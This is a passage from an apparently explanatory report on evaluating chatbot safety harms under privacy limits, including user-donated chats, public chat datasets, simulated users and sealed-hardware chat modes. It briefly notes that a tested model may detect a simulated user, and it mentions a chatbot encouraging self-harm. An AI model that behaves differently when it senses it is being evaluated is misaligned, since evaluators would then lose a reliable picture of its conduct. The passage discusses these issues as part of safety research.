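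Combining totals can reveal private information. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. An evaluator that could ask unlimited questions about the same chats could subtract one answer from another in the same way, so the company that holds the chats has to limit the questions or add noise to the answers.

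### Chats that users give away

Evaluators can also ask users for their chats instead of going through the AI company. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) studied the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, whom the data company Measure Protocol had recruited and paid. The histories contained more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. The researchers received the histories without direct identifiers and let only authorised team members see them. They used about 41,500 conversations on health and 43,100 on finance to find out when an AI's answers confuse people.

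The collection is large enough for a safety evaluation, though this study was not one. At the rate in OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, the donors' histories would contain about 56 self-harm violations. Donors contributed more than 400 prompts each on average. An evaluator could follow one person through four months of conversations and see a delusion or dependence develop, which neither clusters nor totals would show.

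In Europe, the GDPR would help a project that collects chats donated by users. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so a company cannot normally stop its users from obtaining their chats and giving them to a researcher. Article 9 generally prohibits processing health data, but it makes an exception when the donor gives explicit consent. That consent doesn't cover friends and relatives the donor wrote about, so the evaluator still has to protect them.

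The main weakness of donated chats is that the people who volunteer them may not represent all users. People in a suicidal crisis are unlikely to join a paid research panel, and people who have died can't join one. The medical evidence on how much this matters is mixed, since asking for consent skewed the sample of heart patients in Michigan but not the one at the Mayo Clinic. Few of the donors used Gemini, which accounted for only 1,185 of the health conversations. Evaluators could use donations to show that a harm occurs and how it develops, but they should be careful about estimating how common it is among all users.

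Public collections of chats are easier for evaluators to obtain but less informative. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat gave less accurate forecasts than private ChatGPT traffic, especially for agents. WildChat's contents help explain why. Tamkin and colleagues found that neither WildChat nor another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, resembled ordinary use of Claude. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test a model's limits.

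Publishing chats also creates a conflict between privacy and safety research. WildChat's publishers had removed identifying details, but according to Annamalai and colleagues it still contained several sensitive chats, which are no longer in the dataset. Their removal was good for the people concerned, but it also took out some of the conversations that an evaluator of mental-health risks would most want to read.

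### Invented users

A synthetic user is a model that plays a person. The evaluator gives it an age, a history and a problem, then lets it talk to the chatbot for as many turns as the test requires. No real person's privacy is at stake unless the evaluator bases the character on someone's actual chats. The evaluator can also change one fact at a time, for example by making the same lonely user 15 instead of 40, and see whether the chatbot's replies change.

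Clio's accuracy test suggests one limit of using a model to simulate users. When Tamkin and colleagues asked a model to write chats about dangerous subjects, its writing was evasive, and they think the poor quality of these chats partly explains why Clio's accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. They used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, so an ordinary model might be even less likely to play an extremist or a person planning suicide convincingly. The model being tested may also detect that the user is simulated.

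Even a perfect imitation would show only what the chatbot does with that kind of user. To estimate how many people are harmed, the evaluator would also need real data on how many such users there are.

### When there are no chats to read

Every method that uses real conversations depends on someone having kept them. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a mode in WhatsApp in which the company cannot read what users write to its chatbot. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis explains that the chatbot runs inside hardware that Meta designed so that the company cannot see into it. He calls this the first mass-market service to guarantee confidentiality by design instead of by promise.

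Users gain a lot of privacy from such a design. Christakis identifies four ways in which private chats reach outsiders: the company reports them to the police, a government demands them, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains them, or a hacker steals them. A company that cannot read the chats can hardly expose them in any of these ways. But it also can't notice when its chatbot encourages a teenager to harm herself, and it has no readable chats to give an evaluator.

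Privacy law does not cause this loss. Even if the European Parliament classified every safety test as scientific research, these chats would still be unreadable.

Testers could still use their own accounts, and users could donate whatever copies they have on their phones. In principle, the company could also run a test inside the sealed hardware and release only totals with noise added. It would have to build this in from the start, and users would have to trust that nothing else came out. Nobody could read a sample to check whether the test had classified chats correctly, so the error that turned 75 harmful chats into 2,000 flags would be much harder to correct.

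Zero-retention contracts with business customers can have the same effect as hardware. Anthropic excludes certain customers with these contracts from Clio, even when searching for misuse. The 2026 pilot excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers, with or without such a contract, so outside evaluators learned nothing from it about how Claude behaves inside companies, where agents may have access to customer files and payment systems.

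Hospitals need records to treat patients, so medical researchers argued about access to data that already existed. But an AI company can often provide its service without keeping the conversation, and the copyright case gave companies a new reason to store less.

When the AI company keeps no logs, its business customer may still have some. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer mortgage questions has reasons to record what the chatbot told people. An evaluator could ask the bank for those records, but the bank would then be the controller, with its own lawyers and concerns about fines, and probably no experience of sharing chats with safety researchers.
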